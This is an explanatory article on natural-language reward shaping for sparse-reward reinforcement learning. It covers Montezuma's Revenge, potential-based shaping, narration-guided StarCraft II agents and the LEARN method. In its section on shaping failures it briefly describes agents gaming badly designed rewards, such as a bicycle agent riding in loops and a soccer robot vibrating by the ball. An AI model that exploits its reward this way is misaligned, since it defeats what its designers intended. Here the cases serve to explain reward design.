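# Natural language reward shaping for sparse-reward reinforcement learning

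## What is language reward shaping, and why use it when reward is rare?

Language reward shaping uses ordinary sentences to help train reinforcement learning agents. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Many tasks give that reward only at the end, and an agent that begins by acting at random may never reach it. Language reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. Someone writes down what the agent should do ("climb down the ladder, then jump to the rope"), a model scores how well the agent's behaviour fits the sentence, and the training program turns the score into extra reward. The first experiments, between 2017 and 2019, used Atari games and the strategy game StarCraft II. More recent experiments use large pretrained models that take in both images and text to score the behaviour.

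### One room of Montezuma's Revenge

A common example of a task with rare reward is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s. The player moves between rooms, avoiding enemies and collecting items such as keys and daggers. The first level alone has 24 rooms (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The player starts on a platform near the top of the first room. To score any points, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by rope to a ledge on the right, climb down another ladder, go left along the floor past a rolling skull, and climb a ladder on the far side to reach a key. The player loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull, and scores nothing before getting the key.

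We can describe the room using a few reinforcement learning terms, defined here as in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The state is the situation at one moment, including where the player stands, where the skull is, and whether the key is still there. An action is one move of the joystick. After each action, the environment, here the game, produces a new state and a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and it may involve chance, such as choosing "left" with probability 0.7. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of its states and actions.

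The agent's objective is the return, which adds up all future rewards and gives the later ones less weight:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. With γ = 0.99, delaying a reward by a hundred steps cuts its weight to about 0.37. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function and γ together make up a Markov decision process. Laud (2004) explains in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that "Markov" means the best choice depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. Sentences do not fit this condition very well, since whether someone has "jumped over the skull while going left" depends on what they did a moment ago.

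The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the reward that comes from the game itself. It is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere and positive only when the agent completes the task. Rewards in language-model training are often sparse too. Yang and colleagues describe the typical setup as zero reward for every intermediate step and a single score once the answer is complete.

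### Why zeros teach nothing

Sarsa, a classic learning algorithm, shows the difficulty in one line of arithmetic. It keeps an estimate Q for every pair of state and action, namely the return the agent can expect after taking that action in that state. After each step, in the version that Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, write out, the algorithm moves the estimate a little way in the direction of this error:

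reward + γ × Q(next state, next action) − Q(current state, current action)

Suppose all estimates start at zero. Until the agent touches the key, every reward is also zero, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 and the estimates don't change, even after a thousand episodes. The agent learns no more from an episode in which it reaches the last ladder than from one in which it walks off the first platform.

Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have the same problem. In their simplest form, they make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, so a return of zero produces no adjustment. A neural network starts from random numbers instead of exact zeros, so its estimates do drift, but the drift is unrelated to the key. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem geometrically. Under sparse reward, the slope that training follows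 is nearly flat, and the updates amount to a random walk through the network's parameters.

If the agent reaches the key after 300 actions, it still has to work out which of them mattered. Laud calls this the temporal credit assignment problem. Jette Randløv encountered it while training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle. The agent turns the handlebars back and forth several times before the bicycle falls over, and the punishment doesn't show which turn caused the fall. With no other feedback, the agent needed about 500 falls to learn to balance, as Randløv (1998) reports in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). She attributed the slowness partly to the sparse feedback. Her agent still got feedback more often than one in Montezuma's Revenge, because falling off a bicycle is easy and it fell in every early episode.

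### What a few payments on the way can save

A corridor example shows how long an agent can take to find a rare reward by chance. The squares are numbered 0 to n, with a wall behind square 0 and the only reward on square n. The agent starts on square 0 knowing nothing, and steps left or right with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only step right. Getting from square 0 to square 1 takes one step. Getting from 1 to 2 takes three on average, because half the time the agent steps back to 0 first. The next square takes five and the one after that seven. Since 1 + 3 + 5 + … (n terms) equals n², the agent needs n² steps on average to reach the reward, or 400 steps when n = 20.

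If squares 5, 10, 15 and 20 each give a reward, the corridor divides into four five-square stretches. Each takes 25 steps on average, so the expected total falls to 4 × 25 = 100. This assumes that the agent learns a stretch after crossing it once and retains what it learned, so that each rewarded square acts as a wall that stops it from wandering back. If the agent forgets, or doesn't respond to the reward at all, it wanders as before and the expected time is still 400 steps.

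Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance, so splitting a distance D into stretches d₁, d₂ and so on replaces D² with d₁² + d₂² + …, which is always smaller. The speedup is at most a factor equal to the number of stretches, and only equal stretches reach that limit. The corridor's four equal stretches therefore cut the time to a quarter. Badly placed rewards help much less. For example, rewards on squares 2, 4, 6 and 20 give 4 + 4 + 4 + 196 = 208 steps.

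The distance in their proposition is between the untrained network and one that solves the task, measured in the space of the network's parameters. They assume that learning the subtasks in order follows a fairly direct path through that space because an expert chose the subtasks. That is a reason to hope the path is short, but it doesn't prove it.

The corridor is also more forgiving than Montezuma's Revenge, since the agent can undo a wrong step and lose only time. If every wrong step sent the agent back to square 0, reaching square 20 would take about 1.6 million steps on average. Waypoints every five squares would reduce this to roughly 630, including the walks back over familiar ground, again assuming that the agent retains what it has learned. The square law limits the saving in the original corridor, but it doesn't hold where mistakes are fatal. Intermediate rewards should therefore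 matter most in rooms like the one with the skull.

### Why the form of the payment matters

The idea of rewarding progress comes from animal training. A trainer who wants an animal to press a lever can wait for it to do so by accident, or can feed it whenever it moves closer. Laud uses this example to explain the term "shaping". In reinforcement learning, a shaping reward is an extra reward that the training program adds to the task reward to guide learning. The agent receives only the sum, so it cannot separate the task reward, which its designers care about, from the shaping reward.

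The best-known warning about reward shaping comes from another bicycle experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted their agent to balance and ride to a goal. They added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so each lap of a circle gave a net positive reward. As Behboudian and colleagues retell it, the agent rode in a loop to collect the shaping reward repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) pairs this example with a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

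The same thing could easily happen in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the key is worth 1, and a designer adds a reward of 0.2 each time the player climbs down from the ledge to the floor. If going up and down took two steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 that repeated this forever would collect a discounted total of about 10, while fetching the key would earn at most 1. Climbing up and down forever would be the optimal policy, so a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

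Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the payment. Their remedy starts from a potential function, written Φ, which gives each state a score for how promising it looks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares it to a topographic map that guides the agent towards the peaks. The shaping reward for a step is then the discounted change in potential:

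γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let the ledge have a potential of 0.5 and the floor 0.7, again with γ = 0.99:

- From the ledge down to the floor: 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.193
- From the floor back up to the ledge: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.205

When the agent goes back up, it loses slightly more than it gained on the way down, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping rewards of this form leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance.

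When the agent keeps its estimates in a table, shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the table at Φ, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. The agent then starts with somebody's rough guess about which parts of the room are worth visiting, instead of all zeros.

The guess can still be poor. Policy invariance concerns which policies are best, not how long an agent takes to find one. *RECREG* (2026), which studies how to keep agents within safety rules while they learn, tested two shaping rewards developed from the potential-based idea on a small grid world. One made learning steadier, and the agent converged on an optimal policy. The other used an automatically generated potential, and learning became slightly unstable and the agent settled on a worse policy.

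### Why put the guidance into words

Someone has to supply the potential function Φ, and Behboudian and colleagues point out that people may find it difficult or impossible to express their advice in that form. In the first room, for example, the obvious choice, closeness to the key, misleads the agent almost at once because the route first goes right and down, away from the key. A better function would need the position of each ladder, the rope and the ledge, and a programmer would have to write a new one for the next room.

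Yet anyone who has watched the game for a minute can say "jump over the skull while going to the left". Language appeals to Goyal and colleagues mainly because people with no training in the field can write such instructions, and so could teach an agent new skills. They also see a practical advantage in turning the sentence into reward rather than, say, using it to guide the choice of actions. The rest of the training program stays the same, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm works.

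Turning a sentence into a numerical reward is difficult. Given the instruction "Jump over the snake", the system first has to link "snake" to certain pixels on the screen and "jump" to one of the available actions, a problem that researchers call grounding. Instructions also leave out steps. If the snake is on the other side of the room, the agent must walk up to it before jumping, but a scorer based only on the literal words would give no reward for the walk. Wording varies from person to person. One may write "jump" where another writes "hop", and one may write only "collect the key" where another spells out the obstacle, the ladder and the final leap. Human players sort all this out without noticing. When a model misinterprets an instruction, the error goes straight into the reward, and the agent learns whatever behavior that reward encourages.

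Researchers gave advice to learning agents before they used language to shape reward. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) let an observer make suggestions during training, but only in a simple programming language. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) aimed to use plain English. In its task, taken from the RoboCup simulated soccer competition, three players had to keep the ball away from two opponents for as long as possible. One part of the project translated English into formal rules, and got about a third of new sentences completely right. The other part took formal rules and changed the agent's estimates of its actions, adding 2.0 for recommended actions and subtracting 2.0 for discouraged ones, without changing the reward. Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within eight metres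 clearly helped, as did advice to pass into an empty quarter of the field, but advice against passing along the edge brought no consistent benefit. The group tested the two parts separately, so it did not measure how the translator's mistakes would affect an agent.

### Three design choices

Later methods use language to compute the reward. They differ mainly in what they compare with the words, how they reward a match, and where the words come from.

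A shaping method can compare the instruction with the agent's actions, the states it reaches, or the subtasks it has completed. Actions are the simplest to handle. If the instruction mentions jumping and going left, a model can check whether the agent has been doing a lot of both, without having to recognise a skull. But it cannot distinguish a jump over the skull from a jump on an empty stretch of floor. Comparing the words with the screen could make that distinction, but the model would have to learn what "skull" refers to in the pixels. A method that waits for a completed subtask, such as "the player has reached the floor", has a more definite event to judge, but it gives rewards less often, and an agent that never completes the subtask still gets none.

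The designer must then decide how to turn the result of the comparison into reward. One option is to use a score for how well the behaviour so far fits the sentence as the potential, and give the agent the discounted change in that score, as in LEARN, the method of Goyal and colleagues. The other is to give a fixed bonus when the score passes a threshold or the agent completes a subtask, as in ELLA, a method from 2021. A bonus is easy to build and understand, but it brings back the bicycle problem unless something stops the agent from collecting it more than once. Huang and colleagues describe a common safeguard for tasks with a list of instructions. A pointer marks the current instruction and moves to the next once the rewards for that instruction add up to a set amount, which limits how much the agent can collect from any one instruction. If the scores are too high, though, the pointer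 moves on before the agent has carried out the instruction.

The words may come from the person who wants the task done, from paid annotators who describe clips of play, from a program that fills in templates, or from a language model. These sources differ in cost and in how much of the solution they reveal. Huang and colleagues use expert walkthroughs, which break the whole task into a sequence of instructions. These are close to the ideal row of waypoints in the corridor, but the writer must already know the route. Someone can write "Get the key" without knowing the route, but the agent must then find the rope, the ledge and both ladders by itself.

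## What happens when an agent is paid for each step of a narration?

The simplest use of language in reward shaping is a checklist. A person writes down the steps of a task in order. While the agent plays, a model compares the game state with the current step. When the two match, the training program gives the agent a fixed extra reward, called a subtask bonus, and moves to the next step. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) used this design in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* for what they describe as the first agent to learn Atari games with the help of English instructions.

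### How the pointer works

Their example for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge splits the route to the key into seven steps, beginning with "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope" and ending with "Get the key". At the start of an episode, the pointer is on the first step, and the agent can earn a bonus only for that step. When the agent has climbed down the ladder, it gets the bonus and the pointer moves to "Jump to the rope". Climbing down the ladder again then earns no bonus.

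The pointer stops the agent from collecting one bonus forever. In the earlier ledge example, endless climbing earned more reward than the key, but now the climb earns a bonus only once. A list of seven steps can give at most seven bonuses per episode, although even these can change which policy is best, for instance by favouring the listed route over a shorter one.

The pointer also makes the reward depend on the past, since the same climb earns a reward at one moment and not at another. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this idea. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them in response to events, and a rule for what reward to give in each state. In one example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward and moves to a second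 state when the agent picks up the coffee. From there, reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

Reaching the office is therefore worth 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so the reward depends on both the agent's position and the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that the policy should take both as input. An agent that sees only its position has to behave the same way with or without coffee. A narration pointer is a reward machine whose states form a single line, so the same advice applies. Kaplan and colleagues had already done this by giving their agent the current instruction along with four recent frames of the game.

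### Training a model to check the steps

The model that checks the steps must be trained on examples of screens that satisfy each command. Kaplan and colleagues found no such dataset for Montezuma's Revenge, so they wrote a template-matching program that locates objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them. They played through the game several times, and the program listed which commands each short run of frames satisfied. This produced 15,000 frames for training, and a separate playthrough produced another 3,000 for validation.

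They then trained two networks together. One turns a pair of frames, which shows the player's motion, into a list of ten numbers. The other is an LSTM, which reads the command word by word, so it can take account of word order, and also produces ten numbers. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get their dot product. Training pushes the dot product above zero when the frames satisfy the command and below zero when they don't. During play, a positive dot product counts as a completed step.

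An earlier test on the game Breakout, which used 23 sentences such as "The ball is to the right of the paddle", gives some idea of how much language this involves. A model that ignored word order did barely better than one that ignored the screen, because swapping "ball" and "paddle" reverses the meaning but leaves the same set of words. The LSTM cut the error to about 4%. But the model without word order matched the LSTM once the group replaced "paddle" with the made-up word "paddle2" at the start of a sentence, because the network only needed an arbitrary label to tell the sentences apart.

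Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the Montezuma's Revenge model could recognise commands in an unfamiliar room. They retrained it without any frames from the second room, then validated it on a playthrough that included that room. The overall error was 0.0013, compared with 0.0020 for the model trained on every room. This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. All the commands remained in training, so the test didn't cover new wording, and some of the validation frames came from familiar rooms. Every nonzero error for a single command was 0.067, or one in fifteen, which suggests that the test had few examples of each command.

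The test also covered only the model that checks the steps. While watching the agent train, the group had the impression that it struggled with the first ladder it had to climb down, then often managed later ones on the first try.

### Scores in Montezuma's Revenge

Kaplan and colleagues used A3C, a learning algorithm that plays many copies of a game in parallel and adjusts the policy directly. Without shaping, it consistently scored 0 after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. The actions it had learned usually got the player killed almost immediately.

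The group then added bonuses for reaching hand-picked locations in the first room, still without language. The agent consistently left the room and averaged 400 points before it reached the end of the list. With English commands and the learned model, it scored 500 after 10 million frames and 3,500 after 60 million. The best of seven other algorithms with published scores at 10 million frames had scored 76.4, and the top entry on a public leaderboard, with no stated training time, had scored 2,500.

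These were strong scores in 2017, but the other agents had to find the route by themselves. The instructed agent had a list of 21 instructions for the first room and more for the next seven. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and argue that such help is the purpose of the method. They also cite an agent that had no instructions but received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Its best run scored 6,600 after 100 million frames, and after 10 million it had explored as many rooms as the instructed agent.

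It is also unclear how much of the score came from the bonuses, because the agent received the ten-number codes for the frames and the command as extra inputs. The group reports no run with the bonuses but without these inputs.

The group had already seen a subtask bonus stop helping in Breakout. They rewarded the agent for keeping the paddle under the ball and penalised it for losing a life. After 12,000 rounds of training, the agent scored over 120 points, more than three times as many as plain A3C. By 36,000 rounds plain A3C had caught up, and by 100,000 it was ahead. The group suggests that the agent had little need of extra rewards because Breakout already rewards every broken brick. They also suggest that staying under the ball becomes a worse strategy once the ball moves faster than the paddle, so continuing to reward it can hold the agent back as it improves.

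### Building marines in StarCraft II

Two years later, a group led from the US Army Research Laboratory applied the method to BuildMarines, a small task within the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind introduced the task in the paper *StarCraft II* (2017). The agent starts with a limited base and gets a reward for each marine it produces before time runs out. To produce one, it has to gather resources, build a supply depot and then a barracks, and train the marine. A random policy averaged less than one marine per episode. The best of DeepMind's standard learning agents averaged 6 after 600 million steps, while two human players averaged 138 and 133.

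The army group first built a mutual-embedding model to check the steps, described in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States for Narration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019). It covers five commands: select a worker, build a supply depot, build the barracks, click on the barracks, and train a marine. The model uses word2vec to turn each word of a command into 128 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, such as "build" and "construct". An LSTM then combines the words into a vector of 256 numbers. Other networks combine the screen, the small overview map and figures such as the player's resources into a second vector of the same length, which represents the game state.

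Training adjusts the distance between the two vectors. Apart from a penalty on large network weights, the model minimises the average of

(‖state vector − command vector‖ − y)²

where y is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatch. Matching pairs therefore move together, and mismatched pairs settle about one unit apart. Waytowich and colleagues set the threshold halfway, at 0.5, and counted anything closer as a match.

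The training labels came from hand-written rules, which detected completed steps while an agent played the game at random. For example, if the number of supply-depot pixels on the screen went up, the agent had just built a depot. The group collected 10,000 states for each command and made 50,000 matching and 50,000 mismatched pairs. They added 50,000 states that fitted none of the commands and used 100,000 of the resulting 150,000 examples for training.

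The model was right on 80.4% of test examples, but always answering "no match" would have scored about 67%, because only a third of the examples were matches. In some of the visible errors, the model confused building a barracks with building a supply depot, which look similar in the game.

Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, then used this model to train an agent. Whenever the distance between the game state and the current command fell below a threshold τ, the agent got a bonus and the pointer moved to the next command. For comparison, they trained one agent with hand-coded subtask bonuses and another with no shaping. All three agents used A3C and trained for 90 million steps.

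The agent without shaping made 10 to 12 marines per episode early in training, then fell to about 5. Both shaped agents improved quickly in the first 10 million steps and ended with more than 30. The agent with hand-coded shaping led at first, with 30 to 35 marines against 25 to 30 for the narrated agent. It then levelled off, but the narrated agent kept improving slowly and overtook it after about 70 million steps.

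### What the hand-coded agent shows

Waytowich and colleagues present this as a win for narration over traditional reward shaping, but the hand-coded agent's result is more informative. That agent went from about 5 marines to more than 30 without any language, so most of the gain must come from splitting the task into steps and rewarding each one. The hand-picked locations in Montezuma's Revenge support this, since they were enough to get an agent out of a room where plain A3C scored nothing.

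Both shaped agents relied on the same rule-based detectors, which rewarded the hand-coded agent and labelled the data for the narration agent's mutual-embedding model. The model could at best reproduce what those detectors found, and it got about a fifth of its test examples wrong. These errors may explain why the narration agent started behind the hand-coded one.

It isn't clear why narration finished ahead, but a difference in inputs might explain it. The narrated agent received the vectors for the game state and the current command. The hand-coded agent received neither, so it had no direct way of knowing which step would earn a reward next. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) later tested step descriptions and step rewards separately, training one agent on up to ten grid-world tasks at once. With descriptions of the current step but no step rewards, performance fell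 quickly as tasks were added. With step rewards alone, the agent learned but struggled because it did not know its current subgoal. With both, it kept a high success rate on all ten tasks. These results make the explanation plausible for BuildMarines but don't prove it, because knowing the current step probably matters more with ten tasks than with one.

Unlike the hand-coded bonuses, language allowed commands to be reworded without retraining the mutual-embedding model or writing new detectors. Waytowich and colleagues trained another agent with commands the model had never seen, and the agent still made 25 to 30 marines. However, the new wordings were close to the old ones. "Build a supply depot" became "construct a supply depot", and "train a marine unit" became "prepare a marine unit". The researchers chose the substitutes themselves, yet the model still placed "choose a worker unit"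 in an ambiguous position. The experiment shows that the model can handle synonyms, but not that it would work with a stranger's own description of the task.

Such restricted language was normal at the time. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) found in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that most work in the area used sentences generated from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary, which made data easy to collect and kept the problems manageable.

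In these experiments, language served mainly as an interface. It saved no programming, because both groups had to write detectors before they could train a model on English. It would save programming only later, when someone reuses the commands. Kaplan and colleagues covered eight rooms by rearranging 18 short commands, and a person who can't program could do the same.

### How far 30 marines is from a solution

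Waytowich and colleagues also made the task easier by cutting the available actions to roughly the minimum it requires. The BuildMarines map already limits actions this way, and according to the DeepMind paper, producing marines would be much harder without the limit. Yet Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had used the full set of actions and no language. They reached 123 marines with a network designed to compare objects on the screen, and 120 with a more conventional network. Both networks trained for 10 billion steps, about 110 times as many as the narrated agent.

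| Agent | Shaping | Training steps | Marines per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard agent, *StarCraft II* | none | 600 million | 6 |
| Baseline, Waytowich and colleagues | none | 90 million | about 5 |
| Hand-coded bonuses, same experiment | subtask bonuses | 90 million | over 30 |
| Narration, same experiment | subtask bonuses and command inputs | 90 million | over 30 |
| Narration with new wordings | subtask bonuses and command inputs | 90 million | 25–30 |
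| Relational agent, Zambaldi and colleagues | none | 10 billion | 123 |
| Two human players | – | – | 133 and 138 |

The networks and training set-ups differ too much to compare the experiments exactly, but by 2019 it was clear that an agent could learn BuildMarines from the task reward alone, given enough practice. Shaping improved sample efficiency, so the agent needed fewer steps to reach a given score. The shaped agent got to 30 marines quickly, but these experiments provide no evidence that it would have reached 120.

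### When a straight list is too rigid

A pointer rewards only the current step, so an agent that finds a sensible way to do the third step before the second gets nothing for it. This is fairly harmless in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the layout forces most of the order. A pointer is less suited to BuildMarines, where following the five commands once produces one marine. To produce thirty, a player has to keep training marines at the same barracks and add another supply depot when the limit on units gets close. A reward machine can represent this with loops and branches, which a single line of steps doesn't have.

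A strict order is more useful for measuring progress. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides Montezuma's Revenge into eight ordered subgoals to test a system that plans its moves with a simulated copy of the game. A counter advances only when the player completes the next subgoal in the real game, and no agent learns from it as a reward. The system completed five of the eight subgoals.

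Mistakes by the checking model are a more serious problem for a pointer. If the model wrongly detects a completed step, the agent gets a bonus it hasn't earned, and every later check uses the wrong instruction. Even rare mistakes matter because the model checks constantly. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false detection, the pointer would move too early after 100 checks on average. Huang and colleagues later studied pointers that rely on noisy scores from vision-language models.

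Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, replace the pointer with a set of probabilities, one for each step the agent might have reached. A language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model checks the images. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has completed a step at a given moment. The checking model detects 90% of real completions and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. After one detection, the probability that the agent has really completed the step is

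(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Here the agent gets about a third of the bonus, because its reward is the change in the estimated total it has earned so far. An ordinary pointer would give it the whole bonus and advance to the next step. The machine can also include physical constraints. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it opens, a false detection of an open drawer can't complete the task while the drawer is locked.

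Across a grid world, a robot-arm task and a 3D collection task, this method had higher success rates than earlier rewards based on vision-language models. It still needs some correct labels, because Parac and colleagues estimate how often the model is wrong by comparing its answers with the true state of the environment in recorded trajectories.

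## How did LEARN turn an instruction into a reward in Montezuma's Revenge?

In LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), Goyal and colleagues used one sentence to describe the whole task, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". Unlike a pointer, this method doesn't need a list of steps or a model that can tell when each step is complete. A neural network estimates whether the agent's joystick moves so far fit the sentence. The training program turns changes in that estimate into a small reward at every step, so the agent gets feedback before it has completed anything.

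The network first learns from recordings of people playing the game. It then supplies the extra reward while an agent learns a new task, described by a new sentence, in a room that the network didn't see during training.

### Recorded games and paid descriptions

The recordings came from a public collection of Atari games that volunteers played in their web browsers. It includes 668 episodes of Montezuma's Revenge, about twelve and a half hours of play, with scores from 100 to 27,900. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, trained agents to imitate these players directly. An agent that imitated all the recordings averaged just 7 points, and one that imitated only the top 5% of games averaged 36.

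LEARN uses the recordings only to connect words with moves, so the players in them don't have to play well. For example, a recording of someone walking left into a skull still shows what walking left looks like.

Goyal and colleagues extracted 2,708 three-second clips from 20 of the recordings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, watched the clips and wrote instructions for doing what the player did. After the group removed low-quality instructions, 6,870 remained, about two and a half per clip.

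The filtering left plenty of rough English. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) reused the data in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and gave some examples. One worker wrote "RUN STRIGHT TOWRADS LADDER" and another "climb up of the laddar and go the left". "Walk to the bars" has no spelling mistakes, but a reader would need to see the clip to know which bars. These sentences are closer to what an ordinary person might type than the 18 fixed commands in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

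Fourteen of the level's 24 rooms supplied the training data, and the group kept the other ten for validation and testing.

### Counting the moves

LEARN receives an action-frequency vector instead of the clip itself. The vector has eight numbers, one for each action available in the game, giving the fraction of time steps on which the player chose that action. If the player has pressed "left" once, the entry for left is 1 and the rest are 0. If the player then presses "up", the entries for left and up are both 0.5.

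In one example from Goyal and colleagues, the instruction is to jump over the skull while going to the left. If the agent moves left three times, jumps, and moves left three more times, its action-frequency vector has 0.86 for left and 0.14 for jump, which should score high. If it moves right three times, up twice and left twice, the vector has 0.43 for right, 0.29 for up and 0.29 for left, which should score low.

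Goyal's dissertation proposal, *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, describes how the clips became training examples. The program picks two random moments in a clip and counts the moves between them. It can do this many times with the same clip, so a few thousand clips could yield the 160,000 training pairs and 40,000 validation pairs that Cao and colleagues report. The segments also vary in length, which should help later because the network has to score an agent whether it has made only a few moves or hundreds.

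A segment paired with its own clip's description is a positive example. The program makes negative examples in two ways:

- It keeps the vector and swaps in a description picked at random from the rest of the data.
- It keeps the description and swaps in a random vector.

Swapping the description forces the network to use the words, since the same moves can appear with a sentence that fits or one that doesn't. But some of these labels must be wrong. Players often walk left, so the program will sometimes pair a clip of someone walking left with "go left" from a different clip and label the pair as unrelated.

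The random vectors probably matter for a different reason. An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random, while the people in the recordings were mostly trying to get somewhere. Without these examples, the network might first receive such mixtures of actions as input when it was already being used to compute rewards.

### Reading the sentence

The network has one branch for the moves and one for the words. The first passes the action-frequency vector through three layers, which turn it into a longer list of numbers. For the second, Goyal and colleagues tried three language encoders:

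- **InferSent** is a model that other researchers had already trained to represent whole sentences. It turns each sentence into 4,096 numbers. Goyal and colleagues left it unchanged and trained only a layer that shortens its output.
- **GloVe+RNN** starts with ready-made lists of 50 numbers for individual words. A recurrent network, trained from scratch, reads the words in order and combines them.
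- **RNNOnly** has the same design, but the lists for the words also start out random, so it has to learn every word from the game descriptions.

InferSent encodes the most information about English at the start but can adapt the least to the game. RNNOnly starts with no information about English, but it can learn that "bars" relates to climbing in this game, or that "laddar" and "ladder" go with the same moves.

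The network joins the outputs of the two branches and passes them through more layers to produce two probabilities, one for RELATED and one for UNRELATED, which add up to 1. According to Cao and colleagues, LEARN classified about 82% of examples correctly. A perfect score was impossible because some of the "unrelated" pairs actually matched.

### From a probability to a reward

While the agent plays, the program counts its moves since the start of the episode and gives LEARN the resulting vector along with the task's sentence. The potential function is the difference between the two probabilities:

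φ = p(RELATED) − p(UNRELATED)

This runs from −1, when the network is sure that the moves don't fit, to +1, when it is sure that they do. The shaping reward is the discounted change in potential:

language reward = γφ(now) − φ(before)

Suppose one more step to the left raises the network's probability of RELATED from 0.60 to 0.65. The potential then rises from 0.20 to 0.30. With γ = 0.99, the reward is 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.097. Other changes give these results:

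| φ before | φ now | Language reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.097 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.003 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.102 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.002 |

As with the ledge and the floor in the first room, the agent can't keep earning reward by moving the score up and down. If γ were exactly 1, the language rewards for an episode would add up to the last potential minus the first. Goyal and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal for the task reward stays optimal when the language reward is added.

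The program multiplies the language reward by a weight λ before adding it to the task reward. The group chose λ and the language encoder by validation. The example command in the public code, prasoongoyal's *rl-learn*, sets λ to 1, which would leave the 0.097 unchanged.

Because the vector covers the whole episode so far, each move counts for less as the episode goes on. If a third of the agent's first 9 moves were to the left, another step left raises that share from 0.33 to 0.40. After 300 moves with the same share, another step left raises it by only about 0.002. If the potential follows the share of left moves, the agent gets a strong hint in the first seconds of an episode and hardly any by the end. This is tolerable in a short task, but in a long one the guidance would fade as the agent neared the goal.

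### Fifteen tasks

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks set in different rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Each task has a fixed starting position and goal, with objects such as ladders or skulls along the way. The agent receives a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

For each task, the researchers recorded one successful route and asked Mechanical Turk workers to describe it. They kept three descriptions per task and trained the agent with one at a time. The agent never saw the recorded route, but the descriptions reveal part of it. For a task that involves picking up an item, one worker wrote "Jump Pick Up The Coin And Down To Step The Ladder". Another wrote only "jump up to get the item and go to the right".

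The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Each trained for 500,000 steps, either with the task reward alone or with the language reward added. Goyal and colleagues trained ten agents for every description, for a total of 450 training runs with the language reward.

Without language, the agents completed their task an average of 903.12 times during training. With language, they completed it 1,529.43 times and needed 358,464 steps to reach the other agents' final count. Goyal and colleagues report 60% more completions and a 30% speed-up, which differ slightly from the 69% increase and 28% reduction in steps calculated from these results.

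A bigger problem is that the average covers tasks of very different difficulty. Cao and colleagues report that in task 4, agents without language succeeded about 6,000 times in 500,000 steps, or once every 83 steps, and LEARN seems to have raised the total to about 12,000. In task 6, agents with LEARN succeeded only about 90 times, or once every 5,500 steps.

Task 4 alone could therefore account for more than half of the average gain. If the counts in the original experiment were similar, leaving out task 4 would cut the improvement from 69% to roughly 45%. Doubling the successes in task 6 from 45 to 90 would add only 3 to the average, even though task 6 is closer to the problem that language reward shaping is meant to solve.

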